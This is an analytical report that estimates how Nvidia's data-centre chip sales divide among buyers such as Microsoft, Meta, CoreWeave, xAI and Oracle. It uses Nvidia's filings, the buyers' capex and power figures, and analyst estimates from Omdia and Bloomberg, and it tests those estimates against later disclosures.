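The percentages cover direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. These include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and AI model developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through direct customers. A cloud company or AI model developer can be both if it buys GPUs from Nvidia for one project and finished racks from a server maker for another.

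Press coverage of Nvidia's quarter to July 2025 shows how easily this distinction gets lost. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's filing disclosed two indirect customers that each accounted for more than 10% of revenue and bought mainly through Customers A and B. Fortune (2025) reported that A and B, two "mystery customers", made up 23% and 16% of revenue, and warned that a change in their buying habits could cost Nvidia greatly, which suggests that A and B are themselves enormous owners of AI chips.

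Customers A and B together bought about $18.2 billion of products, and the two indirect customers bought at least $9.3 billion. Most of the indirect customers' purchases are probably included in the $18.2 billion, so adding the four customers' percentages to get 59% of revenue would count many sales twice. The filing supports the narrower conclusion that at least two final buyers each accounted for more than a tenth of Nvidia's sales.

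If Customer A was a server maker and lost a cloud company's order to a rival, Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to the rival. Nvidia would lose the revenue only if the cloud company bought fewer GPUs, which is a different risk from the one in the headline.

### What Nvidia has said about hyperscalers

Nvidia's executives have also described the company's customers by type. Epoch AI collected these statements and worked out which companies each one probably covered. It assumes the statements include purchases made through server makers, partly because hyperscalers were unlikely to be buying half of Nvidia's data-centre products directly.

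In May 2026, Nvidia began publishing actual revenue for a category called Hyperscale and recalculated it for earlier quarters. Nvidia defines the category as public clouds and "the world's largest consumer internet companies". All other data-centre customers go into "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". In August, Nvidia moved one company into Hyperscale and recalculated the figures again. The last two columns show Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue, calculated from Nvidia's May and August tables.

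| Quarter ending | Statement at the time | Companies probably covered | May table | August table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | About 50% | The same four | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | The same four | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | About 50% | The same four | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | None | – | 59% | 69% |
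| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | The same four plus Meta | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | Published split | Not listed | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | Published split | Not listed | – | 55% |

The last statement includes Meta and the earlier ones probably don't, so the slow rise in the stated share, from 45% to just over 50%, is probably misleading. Epoch AI estimates that 50% for the four cloud companies implied about 60% with Meta, so "slightly over 50%" in January 2026 was a fall. The May table also shows a fall in that quarter, from 59% to 54%. In the August table the share barely changes, because the reclassified company bought so much.

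The statement for April 2025 is hard to reconcile with the May table, because four cloud companies can't have bought nearly 50% if a category that includes them and Meta bought only 45%. The reclassified company's purchases were unusually large that quarter, so Nvidia may originally have counted some of those purchases as sales to cloud companies. Epoch AI's guess about which companies were in the group could also be wrong.

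### One company's purchases, by subtraction

Nvidia said it moved the company because of "a change in their business model" but did not name the company. Subtracting the May figures from the August ones gives the company's purchases for each quarter since early 2024. They total $29.5 billion over nine quarters, including $0.2 billion in the first, $4.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter after that. If 82% of the $8.4 billion went on compute, the same share as in Nvidia's total data-centre revenue, it would have bought roughly 160,000 GB300s.

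The company's $4.7 billion was 10.6% of Nvidia's total revenue in the April 2025 quarter, but the only direct customers above 10% accounted for 16% and 14%. So it must have bought at least some of its chips through someone else.

Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management believes the company is SpaceX, according to Benzinga (2026). He put SpaceX's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 5% in the quarter to July 2026 and "more like 3%" in the quarter before. He may be right about the name, but the subtraction gives 6% for that earlier quarter, so his 3% is too low for the company that Nvidia moved.

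### What the split settles

In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was $60.1 billion (56%) from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion (44%) from other data-centre customers. secwatch.observer reports growth of 195% for the second group, which matches the August version of the year-earlier figure ($16.1 billion), not the May version ($20.9 billion). An analyst who mixed the two versions by using the May figure would get growth of 128%.

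These figures give a dollar amount every quarter instead of a vague "about half", which puts an upper limit on the hyperscalers' combined spending on Nvidia's products. Executives still round them generously. The other customers' share was 45% in the quarter to July 2026, but Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (2026) carries the rounded figure in its headline. Gizmodo interpreted the new categories as an attempt to show investors that Nvidia depends less on a few large buyers. Jensen Huang said they would help investors understand the business.

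The split doesn't give chip counts, because both amounts include networking and hyperscalers generally pay less per chip. If they paid 10% less than other customers for the same products, their 56% of revenue would represent 58% of the chips, or about 1.1 million of the quarter's roughly 1.9 million packages.

Nvidia still doesn't disclose which companies are in Hyperscale or what each one bought. Its definition could cover Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as well as American ones. The categories also don't show who uses the chips. A GPU that a neocloud buys and rents to Microsoft would probably count as a sale outside Hyperscale, while one that Microsoft buys and rents to OpenAI would count inside it.

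### Revenue by country

Until late 2025, Nvidia reported revenue by billing location, which is where it sent the invoice. Singapore was the second-largest location in fiscal 2025, with $23.7 billion. According to Nvidia's annual report for that year, customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, and shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue.

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which it said gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. It also recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025:

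| $ billion | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| **Total** | **130.5** | **130.5** |

Counting Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters instead of billing address raises China's share of revenue from 13% to 19%. Companies headquartered in China must therefore have made at least $7.9 billion of purchases through billing addresses elsewhere. Some of those products may have gone to data centres outside China, so the 19% figure does not measure chips in the country.

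Headquarters are a better guide than billing addresses to who controls the chips, but not to where the chips are. An American cloud company's purchases count as US revenue even if it installs the chips in Malaysia, and a Taiwanese server maker's count as Taiwanese revenue even if it is building racks for Texas. In fiscal 2026, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia estimates that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for American and European end customers. Applied to the full $42.3 billion, that share would be about $32 billion, but the true amount is lower because the total includes products other than data-centre hardware, such as gaming GPUs.

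The headquarters figures also help identify the anonymous direct customers. In the quarter to April 2026, customers headquartered in Taiwan bought a total of $12.0 billion of products, and those in China bought $4.6 billion. Nvidia's three largest direct customers bought between $13 billion and $17 billion each, so all three must have been headquartered in the United States. Each could have been a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, or a cloud company buying for itself. The 22% customer of fiscal 2026 must also have been American, since it bought more than all the Taiwanese customers combined. The 14% customer could have been American or Taiwanese.

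That is surprising, because Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron assemble most NVL72 racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that the three shipped about 7,150 racks in April 2026. It values the GPUs in a GB300 rack at $2.52 million, so those racks held about $18 billion of GPUs, $6 billion more than Nvidia's revenue from all Taiwanese customers in the whole quarter. Some of the GPUs may have come from earlier purchases, and Nvidia may treat the American subsidiaries of Taiwanese groups as US customers. More likely, cloud companies bought many of the GPUs from Nvidia and supplied them to the server makers. Some cloud companies may have sold the GPUs to the server maker and bought them back in finished racks, which would explain how Quanta's revenue could include the GPUs' full value.

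## What buyers report about their own spending and chips

Nvidia's figures set an upper limit on the hyperscalers' combined purchases. Analysts use the buyers' own accounts to divide that amount among companies. Large listed buyers publish their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter, but the total includes buildings, power equipment and other long-lived assets as well as chips. A few smaller buyers give more useful figures, such as how many GPUs they run or how much electrical power they have.

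### Checking Nvidia's sales against capex

Capex works best as a check on an existing estimate. Analysts' figures for 2024 imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta for about 11%. Epoch AI multiplied those shares by Nvidia's revenue to estimate the companies' spending on Nvidia products, then compared the results with each company's total capex. The share of capex going to Nvidia grew quickly in 2023 and reached 30% in 2024, which is plausible for companies shifting their spending towards AI.

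Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because a fixed share would mean that Nvidia's part of Meta's capex fell in a year when AI presumably drove most of the extra spending. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 68% in fiscal 2026, to $193.7 billion. At 11%, Meta's purchases would have grown at the same rate, to $21.3 billion. Meta's capex grew faster, to $72 billion, so Nvidia's part would have fallen to a little under 30%. A share of about 13% implies purchases of $25.2 billion, or 35% of capex.

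The increase depends on the assumption that Nvidia's share of Meta's capex should have kept rising, but Meta could have been spending more on buildings for chips it had yet to buy. When Epoch AI roughly estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, so that method does not support the increase. The two percentage points are worth $3.9 billion, which would buy 75,000 to 90,000 Blackwells if 84% of it were spent on compute.

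Companies with the same capex can also buy different numbers of chips. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, but it leases its data centres and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment. Epoch AI puts Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 7% to 8%, above the 6% that capex alone would suggest. Even 8% of that revenue is only $15.5 billion, less than half of Oracle's capex, so the true share could be higher.

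Capex is a much weaker guide to Nvidia purchases for Amazon and Google. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of the money goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and some of the rest goes to Trainium. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, including $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs and probably several times that on everything needed to run them.

If Google spent two dollars on supporting servers, networks and buildings for each dollar it spent on TPUs, the total would have been $36 billion, leaving $54 billion of its capex for everything else. If Nvidia received 35% of that remainder, the same share as at Meta, Google would have bought $19 billion of Nvidia's products, or 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Google instead spent four dollars on support for each dollar of TPUs, the same calculation gives 5%. Epoch AI's estimate of about 9%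 falls within that range, but capex figures are not enough to narrow the range.

### From CoreWeave's megawatts to GPUs

CoreWeave does little except rent out AI chips, so its figures need less untangling. In the filing for its 2025 stock market listing, it gave both the number of GPUs it had deployed and its active power:

| End of year | GPUs | Active power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
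| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, which gives:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all the new GPUs were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each. The rest of the 1,472 watts supplies other parts of the servers and the network. Epoch AI calculated almost the same figure, 1,454 watts, from server specifications. The match supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave's power figures cover computing equipment and exclude cooling and other building loads.

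CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts active power at over 850 MW at the end of 2025. The company's quarterly results that year gave its power capacity but not its number of GPUs. Dividing the additional 490 MW by 1,472 watts per GPU would overestimate the number of new GPUs at 333,000 and the total at 583,000, because Blackwells need more power. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, including each GPU's share of the power used by other equipment.

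Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumed that the delay between Nvidia selling the chips and CoreWeave installing them shrank from about three months early in the year to about five weeks by the end. These assumptions give 247,000 new GPUs and a total of 497,000, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90% interval for the new GPUs, 237,000 to 258,000, looks too narrow. CoreWeave says it is consistently the first to bring new hardware to market, so Blackwells probably made up a larger share of its purchases than of other customers' purchases. If all the new GPUs had been B300s, there would have been only 217,000.

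CoreWeave also owned GPUs that were waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 520,000 GPUs in total, which implies about 23,000 were in storage. Epoch AI's written explanation mentions 79,000, but that appears to be the number CoreWeave needed for the whole next quarter.

### What the revenue check can detect

Epoch AI tested the count by estimating how much CoreWeave's GPUs should have earned in 2025. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for H100s and H200s and $3 for Blackwells, with customers using 80% of the capacity. The estimate was $4.93 billion, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

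The agreement is weak evidence about the number of GPUs added in 2025, because at those rents the 250,000 GPUs CoreWeave had already disclosed would have earned $3.5 billion, about 70% of the total. A 20% error in the number of new GPUs would change the estimate by about $0.3 billion, slightly less than a 10% error in the assumed rent for the older GPUs would.

A second check compares CoreWeave with the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates had 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt in March 2026. At that ratio, 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100-equivalents, only 6% below the estimate for CoreWeave. But Abilene was built around Blackwells, and at 2,080 watts per GPU, a megawatt of GB200s should provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Abilene should therefore have a higher ratio than CoreWeave, where about half the GPUs were older models. Part of Abilene's power capacity may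 not have had chips yet, in which case the match is partly luck.

### CoreWeave's growth in 2026

CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with 1.5 GW of active power, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*. If every GPU added since December was a B300, CoreWeave's fleet grew by 288,000 GPUs to about 785,000.

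CoreWeave's revenue suggests that new power takes about a quarter to start earning money. At Epoch AI's rents, and if everything added since 2024 is counted as Blackwells, the roughly 563,000 GPUs in place at the end of March would have earned $2.5 billion in the second quarter. CoreWeave reported $2.58 billion, which leaves almost nothing for GPUs corresponding to the power added during that quarter. The 785,000 in place at the end of June would have earned $3.7 billion in the third quarter, and *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) put revenue at $3.66 billion. This pattern depends on rents staying at the assumed levels. If the lag is real, an analyst who converts active power into working GPUs on the day CoreWeave reports it will count some of them about three months early.

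CoreWeave also reports contracted power, which reached about 3.7 GW in June, but more than half was not yet active, so the total does not represent installed chips. The company originally expected capex of $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) gives a later forecast of $37 billion to $39 billion. The increase could mean more GPUs, higher prices or an earlier start on capacity for 2027.

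### xAI and Tesla

xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX acquired in February 2026, runs two data-centre complexes in the Memphis area called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates their computing power from the capacity in operation and company statements about the chips inside. It gets about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 3% of Nvidia's AI chip sales since 2022. The method mostly counts chips when a building comes online, so it tends to understate what xAI owns. It also leaves out a reported 12,000 GPUs in Atlanta.

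SpaceX's accounts suggest that it has more hardware than Epoch AI estimates. SpaceWar reports that the company's balance sheet includes $23.85 billion of servers and networking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or $35,000 each. At that price, $23.85 billion would buy about 680,000 GPUs. At $50,000 each, roughly the top price for a GB200 with networking, it would buy about 480,000. Epoch AI's estimate would amount to only about 340,000 GPUs if 200,000 were H100s and the rest GB200s. Hardware that was not yet running and servers for SpaceX's other businesses could each explain part of the difference.

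SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives AI capex of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Gene Munster has suggested that SpaceX is the unnamed company Nvidia moved into its Hyperscale category. That company bought about $23 billion of Nvidia's products in four of the five quarters to April 2026. This is more than SpaceX's entire AI capex of $20.4 billion over nearly the same period, some of which must have paid for buildings and power. If Munster is right, either SpaceX had not yet paid for some of the chips or someone else had bought them. The second explanation is plausible because outside investors own part of Colossus 2.

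SpaceX also claims it was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Its glossary applies the term to infrastructure designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more, so a site can meet the definition before it has a gigawatt of chips running.

Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents of AI training capacity at the end of September 2025. It did not explain how it converted other chips into H100s, and Epoch AI accepts the figure as given. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the figure could represent 120,000 H100s or 47,000 GB200s. It excludes the custom chips that run the driving software in Tesla's cars.

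### Rental fees and gigawatts

Amazon's count of 1.4 million Trainium2s was unusually specific for a hyperscaler. AI developers that rent their chips disclose power capacity more often than chip counts. OpenAI said its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. At CoreWeave's figure of 1,472 watts per H100, the added 0.4 GW would run about 270,000 H100s. OpenAI rents these GPUs, so the owners' totals already include them.

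SpaceX's rental contracts show why fees are a poor guide to the number of chips. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. In *SpaceX*, robonomics calculates that this is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour. An analyst who knew only the fee and assumed $3 an hour would have estimated 420,000 GPUs, almost four times the actual number.

Anthropic's contract is harder to convert into a GPU count because its published terms state the fee but not the number of GPUs. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity across both Colossus complexes. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from public records, attributes the whole fee to Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW. robonomics assumes that Anthropic rents 230,000 GPUs at Colossus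 1 and infers another 95,000 at Colossus 2 from a rate of $5 per GPU-hour. The fee alone is consistent with anywhere from 150,000 GPUs at Google's rate to 570,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Anthropic's other large agreements of 2026 are for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Converting a gigawatt into chips requires knowing what the power figure covers. For B300s, which have a rated power of 1,400 watts, there are three possibilities:

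| What the gigawatt covers | Watts per B300 | B300s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' rated power | 1,400 | 714,000 |
| All computing equipment | 2,258 | 443,000 |
| The whole data centre | about 2,800 | 357,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The number of chips per gigawatt also depends on the type of chip. For Google's TPU v7, Epoch AI assumes about 1,700 watts of computing equipment per chip, or roughly 600,000 chips per gigawatt. Amazon's five gigawatts is also a maximum, and Augment reports that Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon's cloud business runs for ten years.

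## Published estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips, and how they fared

Most of the chip counts in circulation for individual buyers of Nvidia's hardware go back to one set of figures from the research firm Omdia. The *Financial Times* published them in December 2024, and Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals* reproduces its article. The figures are for chips of the Hopper generation bought in 2024:

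| Buyer | Hopper chips |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

The xAI and Tesla figure comes from Data Center Dynamics. Oracle's is calculated from *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that quotes press coverage of Omdia's research. According to the post, Oracle received 163,000 GPUs and AMD made 23% of them, which leaves about 125,000 from Nvidia.

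Omdia bases its estimates on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and information from the supply chain. The press reports don't give error ranges or explain how Omdia weighs these kinds of evidence against each other. Nvidia declined to comment on the figures (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*).

ByteDance and Tencent rank second by number of chips but probably not by computing power. Heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* notes that US export rules limited them to the H800 and H20, which are cut-down versions of Hopper.

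### Omdia's total is too low

Omdia estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle bought 1.2 million Hoppers between them. That would be 44% of the about 2.7 million H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in its fiscal 2025, which covers almost the same period. Nvidia said cloud providers brought in 45% to 50% of its data-centre revenue, but those statements probably leave out Meta. Without Meta, Omdia's total is 975,000, or only 36% of the Hoppers.

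Nvidia (2025) provided a more direct test in March 2025, when it showed a slide at its GTC conference with its figure for 2024 purchases by the top four US cloud providers, 1.3 million Hoppers. Jander (2025), in *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories*, names the four as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Omdia's total for the same four companies is 25% lower than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI suspects that Omdia's figures cover only part of 2024, since they came out before the year ended. If sales rose steadily, the four companies would have reached 75% of their annual purchases sometime in October. Omdia's count could also be lower because it uses server shipments, and a server ships after Nvidia has booked the sale of its GPUs.

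The slide also shows 3.6 million Blackwell dies, or 1.8 million packages, for the same four companies "so far" in 2025. Nvidia had sold only about 300,000 Blackwell packages to all customers by late January, so the Blackwell figure must include orders. If the Hopper figure does too, Nvidia may have delivered some of those chips in 2025. But the Hopper figure, 1.3 million, is 48% of the year's Hoppers, which fits what Nvidia said about its revenue.

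Omdia's methods also produced an estimate of about 1.5 million for Meta's own MTIA chips in 2024. That was far too high, since Meta had reported only "hundreds of thousands" by March 2026.

Omdia's AMD figures are more plausible. It estimates that Meta bought 173,000 MI300s and Microsoft 96,000, and Epoch AI found that Omdia's total closely matched its own estimate of AMD's sales. Epoch AI still treats the two buyers' shares, about 50% and 30%, as high-end estimates, because it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product.

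### Bloomberg's revenue shares

Bloomberg estimates each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue. Catenaa's *Nvidia's Rise Fueled By Fellow Magnificient Seven Members* (2025) describes its sources as financial reports, company presentations and news stories. The estimates changed considerably during 2024. The first column below comes from Business Insider's *A single customer made up 19% of Nvidia's revenue last year* (2024) and the next two from Epoch AI. The last two columns show how each estimator divides the four companies' combined purchases.

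| Company | May 2024 | August 2024 | January 2025 | Split, Bloomberg (January) | Split, Omdia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15% | 19% | 19% | 46% | 45% |
| Meta | 13% | 10% | 9.3% | 22% | 21% |
| Amazon | 6% | 6% | 7.5% | 18% | 18% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6% | 7% | 5.6% | 14% | 16% |

The two splits are almost identical. Bloomberg could have drawn on press reports of Omdia's December figures, but its August shares were already close to them. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both estimators use the buyers' capital spending.

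Bloomberg does better than Omdia on the total. One percentage point of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue was $1.3 billion. Suppose each company spent the average share on networking and software, and divided the rest between Hoppers and Blackwells in the same proportion as Nvidia's other customers outside China. About $0.99 billion of each point then went on Hoppers:

$0.99 billion ÷ $28,200 ≈ 35,000 chips per percentage point

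That gives Microsoft 665,000 Hoppers, Meta 325,000, Amazon 262,000 and Google 196,000. The estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 1.12 million, and including Omdia's 125,000 for Oracle brings the total to 1.25 million, 4% below Nvidia's figure. Assuming a 10% higher chip price would put the total 12% below, still closer than Omdia's. The estimate for Microsoft is probably somewhat high, because it bought Blackwells early and may have spent a smaller share of its money on Hoppers.

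Microsoft's purchases in the previous year raise the same doubt about Omdia's counts. Nvidia disclosed that one indirect customer provided about 19% of its fiscal 2024 revenue, and UBS identified that customer as Microsoft. If UBS was right, Microsoft bought about $11.6 billion of Nvidia's products. At the average compute share for that year and $30,700 a chip, that would have bought about 300,000 H100s. Omdia put Microsoft's H100 purchases at 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Purchases of the older, cheaper A100 could explain part of the difference, but only very large purchases would explain all of it.

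Analysts could reasonably disagree about Microsoft's share at the time. Epoch AI's early estimate of chip ownership, which covered sales through July 2024, allowed for this by using a range of 12% to 25% for the largest buyer.

### Meta's plan for 340,000 H100s

Buyers rarely disclose chip counts, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one in January 2024. Epoch AI interprets it as a plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers during 2024, 52% more than Omdia's estimate of 224,000. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 3 Companies That Pay Nvidia the Most Money* (2024) reports that Zuckerberg told *The Verge* that Meta would own more than 340,000 H100s by the end of the year, a total that would include chips bought in 2023.

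Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft each bought 150,000 H100s in 2023. The Tom's Hardware article doesn't make clear whether this figure covers one quarter or the whole year. It almost certainly covers the year, because Omdia later said that Microsoft's purchases more than tripled in 2024, and its 2024 estimate of 485,000 is 3.2 times 150,000. Omdia's estimates for Meta over the two years add up to 374,000 chips, slightly more than Zuckerberg's figure, so they are consistent with Meta's plan.

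Meta's plan cannot confirm Omdia's estimate either, because Bloomberg's share is also consistent with the plan. That share implies that Meta bought about 325,000 chips in 2024, for a total of 475,000, which is also "more than 340,000". Meta has not confirmed whether it met or exceeded the plan. Its accounts don't settle the question, because the difference of 116,000 chips between 224,000 and 340,000 would have cost about $3.3 billion, only 8% of its capital spending that year.

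To settle the question, Meta would have to publish how many Hoppers it owned at the end of 2023 and of 2024, and say whether the later count included H200s. The H200s matter because Zuckerberg's wider target of 600,000 H100-equivalents covered chips of all kinds. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a November 2024 LessWrong forum post, assumed that H200s would make up most of the difference between that target and the H100s. If so, Meta bought many more Hoppers than the H100 figure suggests. However, the 173,000 AMD chips in Omdia's figures could account for much of that difference instead.

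### Oracle's $40 billion order

In May 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 GB200 chips for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the report (Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*).

The two numbers work out to $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI points out that GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking, so 400,000 GPUs should have cost about $20 billion. A Google order for 400,000 GB200s, reported in August 2024, was priced at about $15 billion, or $37,500 each.

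The price would make sense if each "chip" were a superchip containing two GPUs, which is how SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) treats the GB200. Oracle would then have been buying 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each, close to the per-GPU price of a complete rack.

The Abilene site would not have enough power for 800,000 GPUs. SiliconANGLE gives its planned power as 1.2 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of 2,080 watts of computing equipment per GPU, 800,000 GPUs would need 1.66 gigawatts before any cooling, while 400,000 would need 0.83 gigawatts. The order was therefore probably for 400,000 GPUs, at least for Abilene. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may also cover a later expansion, or equipment other than computers.

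The $40 billion is also more than Oracle's capital expenditure in the four quarters to November 2025, which was about $35 billion. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the 400,000-GPU phase was still unfinished. It estimates that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwells in September 2025 and 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, which would be about 200,000 GB200s. An analyst who divided the $40 billion by an ordinary rack price would have credited Oracle with at least 800,000 GPUs, four times as many as Epoch AI estimates were in place ten months later.

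### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The LessWrong post also collected estimates of Blackwell orders from the 2024 *State of AI* report: 700,000 to 1.4 million GB200s for Microsoft, 400,000 for Google and 360,000 for Amazon, or 1.46 million to 2.16 million in total. Nvidia's slide four months later gave 1.8 million packages for the same three companies plus Oracle. That figure falls within the estimated range if the report counted each package as one GB200, but the estimates for individual companies remain untested.

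Orders are a poor guide to when chips arrive. In late 2024 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimated that Microsoft had ordered 1,400 to 1,500 GB200 racks for the fourth quarter, 70% of them NVL72s, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft's demand for NVIDIA GB200 AI servers*. If the rest were NVL36s, which hold half as many GPUs, the order totaled 86,000 to 92,000 GPUs. But Data Center Dynamics reported that TrendForce found "only limited shipments" of Blackwell that quarter.

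The post also estimated Nvidia's total production, using revenue to choose between conflicting reports. Earlier reports put 2024 output at 1.5 million to 2 million H100s, which was too low to explain Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 of revenue per chip, the post's estimate was 4 million Hoppers, including H20s. The calculation from Nvidia's fiscal 2025 accounts gives 3.7 million.

The forecast that Nvidia would sell 5 million Blackwells in 2025 was less accurate. Jensen Huang later reported 3 million packages through October, and the next quarter's revenue suggests about 800,000 more by the end of December. The forecast was about 30% too high.

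The estimate for Microsoft came from raising Meta's target of 600,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 by 25% to 50%, which gives 750,000 to 900,000. Using the two-to-one ratio of Microsoft to Meta in Bloomberg's later estimates would give 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which rented much of its computing power from Microsoft, had about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the time. That is consistent with both Microsoft figures, so it doesn't show which is more accurate.

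Epoch AI has since adjusted the Omdia and Bloomberg figures to estimate five buyers' shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. It put Microsoft at 21%, Meta at about 13%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7% to 8%, for a total of roughly 60%. For the quarter to January 2026, it lowered every share to bring the total to 53%.

A month after Epoch AI's write-up, Nvidia published its first figures for its Hyperscale category. They were very close to Epoch AI's totals for the three quarters to January 2026, but well below them for the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia later revised the figures to include a company that was probably not among Epoch AI's five. Neither version can be used to check how Epoch AI divided the total among the five.

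TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to buy about 60% of Nvidia's rack systems in 2026, down from about 70% in 2025, as CoreWeave and Elon Musk's companies buy more (forecast published on TrendForce's DRAMeXchange site). The Hyperscale share of revenue in Nvidia's first set of figures also fell, from 59% in the quarter ending in October 2025 to 50% two quarters later. The levels of TrendForce's and Nvidia's shares are not comparable, because Nvidia's revenue includes products other than racks.

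More detailed estimates exist, but few are public. SemiAnalysis sells a model with shipments and installed chips for more than 60 customers.

### Which kinds of estimate did well

Estimates tied to Nvidia's revenue came closest to later disclosures. When an analyst divides a published total among buyers, any excess given to one buyer is taken from another, so the sum stays roughly right. Counts built up buyer by buyer aren't constrained by a total, and Omdia, which counted this way, missed a quarter of the cloud companies' Hopper chips.

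The largest errors were for custom chips, where there is often no sales revenue to check against. Omdia's estimate for Meta's MTIA chips was several times too high, and Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million Trainium2s when the number turned out to be 1.4 million. Press reports of orders gave reasonable totals for Blackwell, but buyers received the chips later than planned, and the reported dollar amounts could cover much more than chips.

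No buyer has published a chip count that could be used to check its estimated share of Nvidia's sales. Microsoft probably bought about twice as many Hoppers as Meta in 2024, since Omdia and Bloomberg agree on this. The ranking of Amazon and Google is less certain because Bloomberg reversed it between August and January.

| Estimate | Source | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US cloud companies bought 975,000 Hoppers in 2024 | Omdia (sum) | Nvidia: 1.3 million | Contradicted: 25% too low |
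| Hopper counts for each buyer in 2024 | Omdia | No buyer has published a count | Untestable |
| Meta deployed 1.5 million of its own chips in 2024 | Omdia | Meta: "hundreds of thousands" by March 2026 | Contradicted |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google provided 32% of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Implies 1.25 million Hoppers with Oracle; Nvidia: 1.3 million | Confirmed for the total only |
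| Meta would own over 340,000 H100s by the end of 2024 | Meta | Meta has not said whether it did | Untestable |
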